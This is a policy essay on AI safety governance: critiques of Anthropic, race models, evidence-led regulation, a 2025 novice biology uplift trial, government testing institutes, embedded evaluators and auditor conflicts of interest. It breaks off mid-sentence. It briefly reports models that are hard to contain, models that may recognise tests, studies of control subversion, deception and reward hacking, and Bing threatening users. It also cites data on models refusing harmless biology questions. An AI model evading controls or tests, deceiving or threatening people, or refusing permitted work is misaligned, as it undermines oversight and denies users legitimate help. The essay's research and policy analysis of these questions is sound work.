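On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

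The first charge is accurate as a description, and Anthropic hardly disputes it, since Amodei says its strategy works only for a company at the frontier. The word "quietly" in the second charge is partly fair. Anthropic published a long explanation of its new policy in February but did not mention pausing in it. On lobbying, Amodei cites the company's part in California's safety law, SB 53, while the Center for AI Safety says Anthropic worked to weaken safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*).

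The signatories agree on much less than their list suggests. Nate Soares wants to stop the development of superintelligence and Guillaume Verdon founded an accelerationist movement, so they can't want the same remedy. They share a distrust of a company that uses safety as a brand, which is a problem for anyone who expects concern for their reputation to restrain AI companies. Anthropic's spokesperson answered the company's critics in general terms, telling Nolan that it remains true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center".

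*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They say many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Several employees also fear that executives will choose profits over safety.

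Nobody can tell from two dozen anonymous sources what share "many" is, since Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees. But these sources know about models that outsiders can't test. Their account is also relevant to METR's verdict that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, because METR based it mainly on what models couldn't do in July.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it may hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that, to improve security, it had already delayed training a recent model.

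Six days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, a delay that Amodei said could grow. So a company can give up its promise to pause and still pause, in this case eleven days after going public, but it can also end the pause whenever it likes. By Anthropic's own argument, halting general release also does little about the risks of using a model internally.

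### Whether a cautious company raises everyone's standards

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". Anthropic hopes to make its rivals more careful by showing that a company can be careful and still succeed. There is some evidence that this has happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed, and such policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

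Companies can copy a written policy more easily than a decision that puts them at a disadvantage. Amodei says Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos-class models, which it first had in February 2026. By October, the company was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Standards still vary across the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, so its grades aren't neutral, but it credited OpenAI and Meta with improvements.

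Critics reply that a cautious company is still another competitor. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a company that takes every precaution whatever its rivals do, but their assumptions imply its effect. If one of two ordinary companies in a race with a 50% chance of disaster became completely cautious, the other would be under less pressure and would do best with a safety level of about 0.82. The cautious company would still win a third of the time, and the chance of disaster would fall to 12%.

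If a completely cautious company joins the two ordinary ones without changing their behavior, the chance of disaster remains about 50%, because those two are still racing each other. An ordinary third company would raise it to 67%. On these assumptions, adding a cautious company hardly helps, although replacing a reckless one with it would help a great deal. Anthropic looks more like an addition, since its founders left OpenAI to start a new company. To help more, Anthropic has to change how its rivals behave and remain cautious itself.

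The model also does not account for timing. Many critics object mainly that another well-funded laboratory makes powerful AI arrive sooner and leaves less time for safety research. Anthropic answers that others would build it anyway, with less care. Neither side can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had never been founded. Other companies can also make Anthropic's argument. Fortune quotes a researcher who says that companies keep building out of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. If each company believes this about the others, all of them can go faster than any of them thinks wise.

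As well as leading by example, Amodei called for binding regulation in June and said that transparency was no longer enough, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that accompanied the November pause, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation and argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers choose to build AI. A binding rule would also leave both companies better off in the race model. Amodei is in effect asking the government to impose a rule that Anthropic has said it can't follow alone.

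## The evidence-led approach

A government that grants Amodei's request for a binding rule faces the evidence dilemma of either acting on weak evidence or leaving people exposed while it waits for more. Bengio and colleagues attribute this dilemma to AI changing faster than evidence about its risks emerges.

Supporters of the evidence-led approach disagree about how much evidence a government should have before it restricts anything, and about who has to collect it.

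### Marginal risk

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 19 other researchers argued in the journal *Science* in July 2025 that AI policy should rest on credible evidence. They pointed out that fields differ in what they accept as credible. Health officials rely mainly on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policymakers also use theory and forecasts. AI policy has no settled standard for evidence yet.

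Bommasani's group wants policymakers to focus on marginal risk, which can be written as a difference:

marginal risk = risk with AI − risk without it.

Suppose 20 in every 1,000 would-be fraudsters succeed using only a search engine, and 30 in 1,000 succeed using a search engine and a chatbot. The chatbot's marginal risk is 10 in 1,000, and banning it would not prevent the other 20 frauds. If most of a danger exists without AI, it may be better to reduce it by means other than restricting AI. To prevent biological attacks, for example, sellers of biological materials could check their customers, which would also stop attackers who never use a chatbot.

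How much danger a model adds depends on what counts as an existing tool. If five companies release equally dangerous models in the same month, each can truthfully say that its model adds nothing to what the other four provide. Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro probably prevented little harm because a rival open model was already better at hacking. A regulator could avoid the problem by comparing all current models with the tools available in a fixed year, such as 2022.

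### The case against waiting

The *Science* article followed a 2024 essay in which Bommasani and a slightly different group said that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell criticised that essay. They agree that evidence is essential, but argue that the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers.

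The evidence-led approach is biased towards harms that are easy to measure. A developer can easily check whether a model insults an ethnic group and train it to stop, but models trained this way still associate groups with different words and ideas, which is much harder to detect. The approach is also biased towards harms that have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings.

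Companies also choose what to reveal. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of its causes, so other developers couldn't learn from it.

Industries have also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco unless it was "supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues print these statements next to a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a California AI bill and ask readers to guess which is which.

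The resemblance is a good reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't show that the members of Congress were wrong. A year before the doctor testified, the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against drawing quick conclusions from quotations taken out of context.

They also complain that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 essay had business interests in AI that the essay didn't disclose. A legislator would want to know about these ties, though they don't refute the essay's argument. The *Science* article does list company ties.

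### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule.

They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. For process rules they think the opposite is true, because such rules can produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 objectives for governments, most of them requirements on the developers of frontier models. Developers would have to:

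- register their models with the government;
- assess the risks themselves and have an independent organisation assess them too;
- report on how people use their models after release;
- report serious incidents promptly;
- make their safety documents available to officials in full and to the public with sensitive parts removed.

The objectives also include protection for whistleblowers. According to Casper and colleagues, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 objectives and partly adopted five, while Britain had adopted one, a government institute to study AI risks.

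A legal duty to keep records would also correct a bad incentive. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, because an email from a worried engineer can help the other side in a lawsuit. A company required to document its risks could no longer protect itself by keeping quiet, and courts could compare its records with those of its competitors.

Casper and colleagues think that the burden of registering a model is practically negligible next to the risks. That is plausible for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. But records are useful only if somebody competent reads them, and a regulator with few technical staff would learn little from a pile of risk assessments.

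The two sides now agree on most of what governments should do first. In the *Science* article, Bommasani's group also warns that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries exploited uncertainty, and says policymakers should not remain idle while evidence is limited. The group recommends testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of harms, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. Bommasani and Casper both helped write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

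Casper and colleagues would require an independent risk assessment, while Bommasani's group would give companies incentives to test and encourage them to work with outsiders. Casper and colleagues also defend using computing power to decide which developers must register, because a company registered by mistake would only have to do some paperwork. Bommasani's group warns against relying entirely on such a crude measure. Neither paper specifies how much evidence would justify restricting a model.

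### When a test is worth the wait

Decision theory can show what that standard depends on, though it can't supply the standard itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model would cause 100 units of harm. Restricting the model prevents that harm but causes a loss of 5 units. A test causes a loss of 1 unit, and it wrongly flags 10% of safe models.

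If the regulator restricts only models that fail the test, the average cost is

*t* + *p*[*dC* + (1 − *d*)*H*] + (1 − *p*)*fC*.

Here *t* is the price of the test, *p* the chance that the model is dangerous, *d* the share of dangerous models the test detects, *C* the cost of restriction, *H* the harm and *f* the false alarm rate.

| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10.00 |
| Restrict at once | 5.00 |
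| Test first, detecting 80% of dangerous models | 3.85 |
| Test first, detecting 50% of dangerous models | 6.70 |

With the better test, the regulator's losses are 1 from the test itself, 0.40 from restricting dangerous models, 0.45 from restricting safe ones by mistake, and 2 from dangerous models the test misses. Testing first has the lowest total loss only if the test detects more than about 68% of dangerous models. Between 15% and 68%, testing is better than doing nothing but worse than restricting at once. This range matters because models that recognise tests may lower the detection rate without anyone noticing.

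Whether the test is worth running also depends on the starting probability of danger, so two people who trust the same test can disagree about whether to run it. If that probability is only 1%, the average loss from doing nothing is 1, which is as much as the loss from the test alone.

The calculation also assumes that the test result arrives before release. Suppose the better test takes up the first fifth of the model's time in use, and that the harm and the cost of restriction are spread evenly over that time. Releasing the model without restrictions during the test has an average cost of 5.28, slightly worse than permanent restriction. Restricting it during the test and lifting the restriction after a pass reduces the average cost to 4.28. When good evidence is slow to arrive, a temporary restriction can therefore have a lower average cost than either unrestricted release during testing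 or permanent restriction.

### If-then commitments

If-then commitments, like those in Anthropic's 2023 policy, let people who disagree about a danger agree on how to respond to it. For example, a town might agree to evacuate if the river rises above five metres. Residents who disagree about whether a flood is coming can all accept that rule, because it applies only if the water rises. Bommasani's group recommends the same approach for AI, and notes that governments already use it in fiscal, climate and disaster policy.

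The promise has to cover inconclusive results too, since AI tests often produce them. Anthropic's policy in May 2025 was to add stronger protections if a model reached a threshold of dangerous ability, or if the company hadn't yet determined that the model was far enough below it. The second condition put the burden of proof on the company, as the strong form of the precautionary principle would, but if the company couldn't meet that burden, it had to add protections rather than face a ban.

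Companies mostly set these thresholds themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary. A company can therefore choose the threshold, run the test, interpret the result and later change its commitment, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

The thresholds can also be vague. OpenAI asks whether a model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". Two testers could accept the same results and still disagree about what "meaningfully" requires. A government has a better claim than a company to settle this, because most of the people at risk are neither the company's customers nor its shareholders. But the government would need the company's data to choose a sensible numerical threshold.

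### The safeguards of 2025

Several companies had to act on such thresholds in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May with extra protections against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections included classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous material and block it. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model needed these protections, and that it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

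OpenAI made the same choice in July for ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. Fortune (2025) reports that the safeguards included refusing suspicious prompts and flagging possibly unsafe requests for expert review. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model crossed its threshold. Google DeepMind also added protections to a Gemini model after an early-warning test raised an alert.

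The companies had some evidence of danger. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Anthropic had also run trials that gave people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that participants with Claude wrote much better plans, with fewer critical errors, than those with only the internet.

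But carrying out a written plan also takes tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words, such as a biologist's ability to recognise when cells look unhealthy. In a 2024 laboratory pilot, Anthropic found no sign that Claude helped, but the pilot had only eight participants and fairly basic tasks, so it could hardly have settled the question. Anthropic then helped to pay for a much larger trial.

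### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4. The researchers had the models' safety classifiers switched off.

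The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them instructions beyond a goal for each task, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Together, these tasks were a safe stand-in for making a dangerous virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

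| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The AI group's success rate on the core tasks was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The difference on the cell-growing task narrowly missed statistical significance.

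Since so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis that combined all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which probably contains the true value given the data and the model's assumptions, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which suggests that AI helped modestly but that this help rarely led to a finished result.

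The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The actual success rate was much lower, which left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. In the invented example, a regulator shouldn't wait for a test that detects fewer than 68% of dangers. The trial meets that standard for a tripling but not for a doubling.

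Whether the result is reassuring therefore depends on how large an increase would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should be designed to detect, and the trial is evidence against an increase that large. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold increase. That estimate is an opinion rather than a measurement, but a government could start from it when setting a numerical threshold.

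AI helped novices far more when they worked only on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

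### Were the safeguards a mistake?

A precaution can be right even if the danger turns out to be smaller than feared. In the invented example, restricting at once is better than doing nothing, even though nine models in ten are safe. In mid-2025, the companies had worrying evidence from written tests, and a laboratory pilot that was too small to be reassuring. The trial's results appeared in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.

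The result suggests that the safeguards prevented little harm from novices in 2025. It doesn't show how well the safeguards worked, because the participants used models without classifiers. It also doesn't apply to trained biologists, who might make better use of the same advice.

The safeguards also get in the way of legitimate work. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused a question about a method used in analysing patient samples. Leading open-weight models answered it, and an expert judged two of their answers better than an older Claude model's. This was only one question, but SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) provides broader evidence. SecureBio regularly gives models hazardous and harmless biology prompts. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless ones until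 early November 2026, when the figure rose to 57%, which shows that refusals can change after release.

The case for safeguards is stronger for newer models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a new analysis of the trial by SecureBio and RAND. The new analysis examined a DNA assembly task in which participants first had to choose the right pieces. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

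That raises the apparent success rate of the hands-on work from 21% to 41%. Bad advice from the models, and not just poor technique, seems to explain many of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. This removes one of the main reasons to expect the 2025 result to hold for current models. It doesn't prove that novices would now succeed, since someone with the right pieces can still ruin the experiment.

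*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by SecureBio scientists, argues that inexperience was never a strong defence, because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without AI. If novices can already do much of the work, the marginal risk from AI is smaller, but the total risk is greater than people thought.

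### The three approaches compared

The three approaches would have led to different decisions about the 2025 models:

| Approach | Before the trial | After the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Precautionary, strong form | No release until the company proves the model safe | Still no release, because a large effect remains possible |
| Precautionary, weak form | Release with affordable safeguards | Keep the safeguards while serious doubt remains |
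| Commercial | Safeguards only if they pay for themselves | Loosen them if refusals drive customers away |
| Evidence-led | Release with temporary safeguards and start a trial | Reduce false alarms and repeat the trial with newer models |

The strong precautionary rule would have blocked the models' release, and with it all their other uses, because of a danger that filters could reduce. The commercial approach gives companies little reason to protect outsiders, yet three competing companies added safeguards voluntarily. They may have feared lawsuits or bad publicity, and filters cost much less than holding back a product. A strict evidence-led rule, under which nobody acts until marginal risk is proven, would have let companies release the models with no extra protection.

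The companies' response was closest to the weak precautionary approach, and a sensible evidence-led approach would have started in the same place. But an evidence-led approach then requires somebody to keep testing and change the safeguards in response, so that a temporary precaution doesn't become permanent by default.

Repeating the trial would be affordable but slow. A researcher who worked on it, writing for METR (2026), says it cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. Four new frontier models appeared while it was running. The researcher proposes starting a new trial about every six months and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. Vaccaro and colleagues go further and suggest using benchmark scores to predict how much each new model would help people. Such predictions need checking, because in the 2025 trial, models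 that beat experts on written questions gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory.

METR's researcher also thinks companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good filters take months to develop and become more accurate with use. Releasing a model between trials may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten its protections. The second condition rules out open-weight models, because developers can't recall them after a worrying trial result.

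## Who does the measuring

AI companies are well placed to run the tests that an evidence-led policy depends on, because they have the models, the computers and most of the experts. But they also have a reason to hope for reassuring results. Governments, the United Nations and non-profit groups have therefore set up bodies that measure AI themselves or check the companies' measurements. These bodies differ in what they may examine, who pays them and what happens after a bad result.

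### Panels that review the research

The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN's scientific panel on AI review evidence that others have collected. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, Britain's AISI provides the secretariat, and more than 100 experts contribute. The experts make no policy recommendations, so a government that wants a treaty and one that wants no new rules can start from the same account of what models can do.

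The UN panel has 40 members from every region, who don't represent governments or employers. It released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI, and its full report is due in 2027. The United Nations called the preliminary report the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, which is generous because the first *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025. The panel does cover more subjects, including farming and human rights. Bengio also co-chairs the panel, so agreement between the two bodies is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

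Neither body can make a company hand over a model or its records, and governments can ignore what either finds. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments not to ignore the findings, telling them "Do not wait", and then left the co-chairs to present the science. It was sensible to separate the call to act from the science, because how long to wait depends on both the evidence and how much a government is prepared to lose. A yearly report also comes too late to help an official decide about a model that goes on sale next week.

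### Governments that test models

AISI tests particular models, often before their release. British taxpayers pay for the work, and companies give the institute access voluntarily. If it finds something dangerous, it can warn the company and publish its results, but it isn't a regulator and can't stop a release.

The American centre, now called CAISI, works in a similar way. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the centre examine their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* reports that the reviews include attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have patched vulnerabilities the centre found. A voluntary system can work well when the company agrees that a flaw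 is real.

In June, days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to it for reasons of national security. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Anthropic denied that the technique the government had flagged was dangerous. It said that rival models could do the same and that officials had shown it almost none of their evidence. The claim about rival models is an argument about marginal risk. Outsiders could have tested it by trying the technique on those models, but they would have needed to know what the technique was. The writer concluded that there was no neutral way to settle the dispute.

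The government has also kept its wider arrangements for testing secret. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that officials won't reveal which companies the testing framework covers, what criteria the evaluators use or who the "trusted partners" with early access are. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing ways to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers, but it is harder to see how a list of the companies involved would help them. CAISSI is more open about its methods, and in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) it asks the public to comment on draft advice about measuring uplift, or how much a model adds to what people can already do.

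### A network without "safety" in its name

The British and American bodies belong to an international network founded in 2024. Its members also include institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced in July that the network had completed its first best-practice guide.

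The guide is advisory and does not require companies to pass any test. Common methods would still be useful, because two institutes could reach opposite verdicts on the same model if their scorers differed as much as those Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared.

The new name doesn't seem to have changed the work much. At their July meeting in Seoul, members compared testing tools and discussed the difficulty of evaluating AI agents, as a network of safety institutes would have done. But "measurement, evaluation and science" describes only how the members work, and leaves out the purpose that "safety" gave their measurements. The institute now justifies evaluation partly on the grounds that trust and adoption depend on understanding why AI systems behave as they do. A network with that aim could spend its time on whether models are reliable enough to sell well, and that work would still fit its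 name.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims. Most have had to work quickly and remotely. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testers sometimes get days with a model where they used to get weeks. They often share one connection that limits how many questions they can ask, and larger tests need more and more computing power.

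In September 2026 several AI companies said they would let evaluators work inside them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to give them the same access as employees, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
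- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed.
- Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
- Goodfire will study models' internal activity during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement that gives Transluce's staff six weeks on site with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and lets them read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace.

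Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and it may not publish results about internal-only models. Worried employees told reporters about those models in November, so the public will learn least about the models that may be most dangerous. An OpenAI Foundation board committee will receive the full findings. If the findings are bad, the committee can question OpenAI's executives, but Transluce can't delay a release.

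Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if it can confirm the information independently or OpenAI formally vouches for it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may tell readers so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the four organisations but argues that these terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees about the access, which it says is not comparable to an employee's.

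The terms also fall short of what many evaluators want. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators get the same access as a company's highly privileged staff. It would allow only temporary redactions, and only to protect such things as security, privacy and trade secrets. It also asks that companies not retaliate against evaluators and that funding continue after an unflattering report. A company's power to end an evaluator's access, which OpenAI has, may discourage criticism even if the company never threatens to use it.

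### Why access is not evidence

Even complete access would only give evaluators the chance to gather evidence, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests judging whether a test supports a claim by asking what the claim is, what the testers tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark that people often cite to support inflated claims about AI's ability to reason.

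When an evaluator checks a sample of a model's transcripts, how the sample was chosen matters more than its size. Suppose a company has a million transcripts, and an evaluator reads 10,000 of them and finds no deception. If the evaluator picked them at random and would recognise any deception in them, the rule of three limits the true rate to about 3 in 10,000, so up to about 300 of the million could still be deceptive. If the evaluator notices only half of all deception, the limit is about 600. If the company picked the transcripts, the result puts no limit on how many of the other 990,000 are deceptive.

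Whether the test matches the claim also matters. Transluce may find that OpenAI's tests are good at detecting deception. That would be useful evidence about the tests, but OpenAI couldn't fairly present it as proof that its models are honest.

Evaluators may also be able to work with something between full access and none. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an audit of Google DeepMind by AVERI, a non-profit that favours secure enclaves. These are protected computing environments where outsiders can examine sensitive material without taking copies away. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already have to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. AVERI's Carly Tryens argues that such rules require audits to be secure but give little guidance on how to secure them.

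### Auditors by 31 December

American companies have made a promise that sounds stronger. On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. In Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord has four layers:

1. Controls within the company monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned.
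2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, gives the dates that the companies agreed with the White House on 3 December. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have any standards to audit against. Each company also aims to convene its board committee by the end of January.

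The accord is voluntary and, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. If an auditor reports that the controls don't work, the matter goes to the board of the company that hired them. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump was also considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools. In a poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

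A weak audit could be worse than none if people trust it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. For example, a company whose chatbot had harmed a child might tell a court that its controls had passed an independent audit, although the auditor had looked only at hacking and biological weapons.

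### Who evaluates the evaluators?

Evaluators have interests of their own. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's members depend on wealthy donors with ties to AI companies and on staff who move between those companies and the groups that test them. It compares AEF-1, the forum's 19-page standard for independent evaluations, with conflict-of-interest rules in medicine and science.

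AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether evaluators work for the company at the time of the evaluation, while the journal *PNAS* asks its authors about the previous four years. One person who worked on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. METR could still correctly answer "No" to the checklist's question, but it disclosed the talks, so readers could allow for them. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for writing medical guidelines. Experts with a relevant tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that tie affects.

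Goodfire's position is awkward in another way, because it is now assessing OpenAI after taking investment in 2025 from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's rivals. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which counts in its favour.

Bak-Coleman shows that the rules have gaps, but not that a conflict of interest has changed a finding, and METR's October review of Anthropic was unflattering. Conflicts could still have subtler effects. For example, an evaluator might not ask for embarrassing records because the company might not invite it back.

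AVERI took no payment for its DeepMind audit and accepts no cash from frontier AI companies or their executives. Refusing this money removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator funded by donations still depends on its donors, and Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes non-profit auditors funded by a mix of companies, governments and private donors, so that no single funder could close an auditor down by withdrawing.

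Evaluators might also be biased towards alarm. People who fear AI are probably more likely to make a career of testing it for dangers, and their organisations have more work when the public is worried. The forum's letter asks every frontier company to bring in several evaluation organisations, and some of its signatories run one. A government that wants fewer rules could also point out that Bengio, who leads both scientific panels, signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

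The signatories are not much of a political faction, however. They include Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that anyone can usefully estimate the risk of extinction; Joy Buolamwini, who campaigns against biased algorithms; and a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. A better answer is that evaluators have published results that don't support alarmism, such as METR's judgment that Anthropic's models pose low risk and the novice biology trial by Active Site, whose co-founder signed the letter.

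The letter proposes using several evaluators with different views and letting them say publicly where they disagree. This would help most if they published their methods before seeing the results, as the Swedish mammography researchers did with their safety limit. Otherwise each could choose the test most likely to confirm what it already believed.

### Medicines and airliners

News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits compulsory. Medicine and aviation have had compulsory checks for decades. In the United States, they compare with frontier AI as follows:

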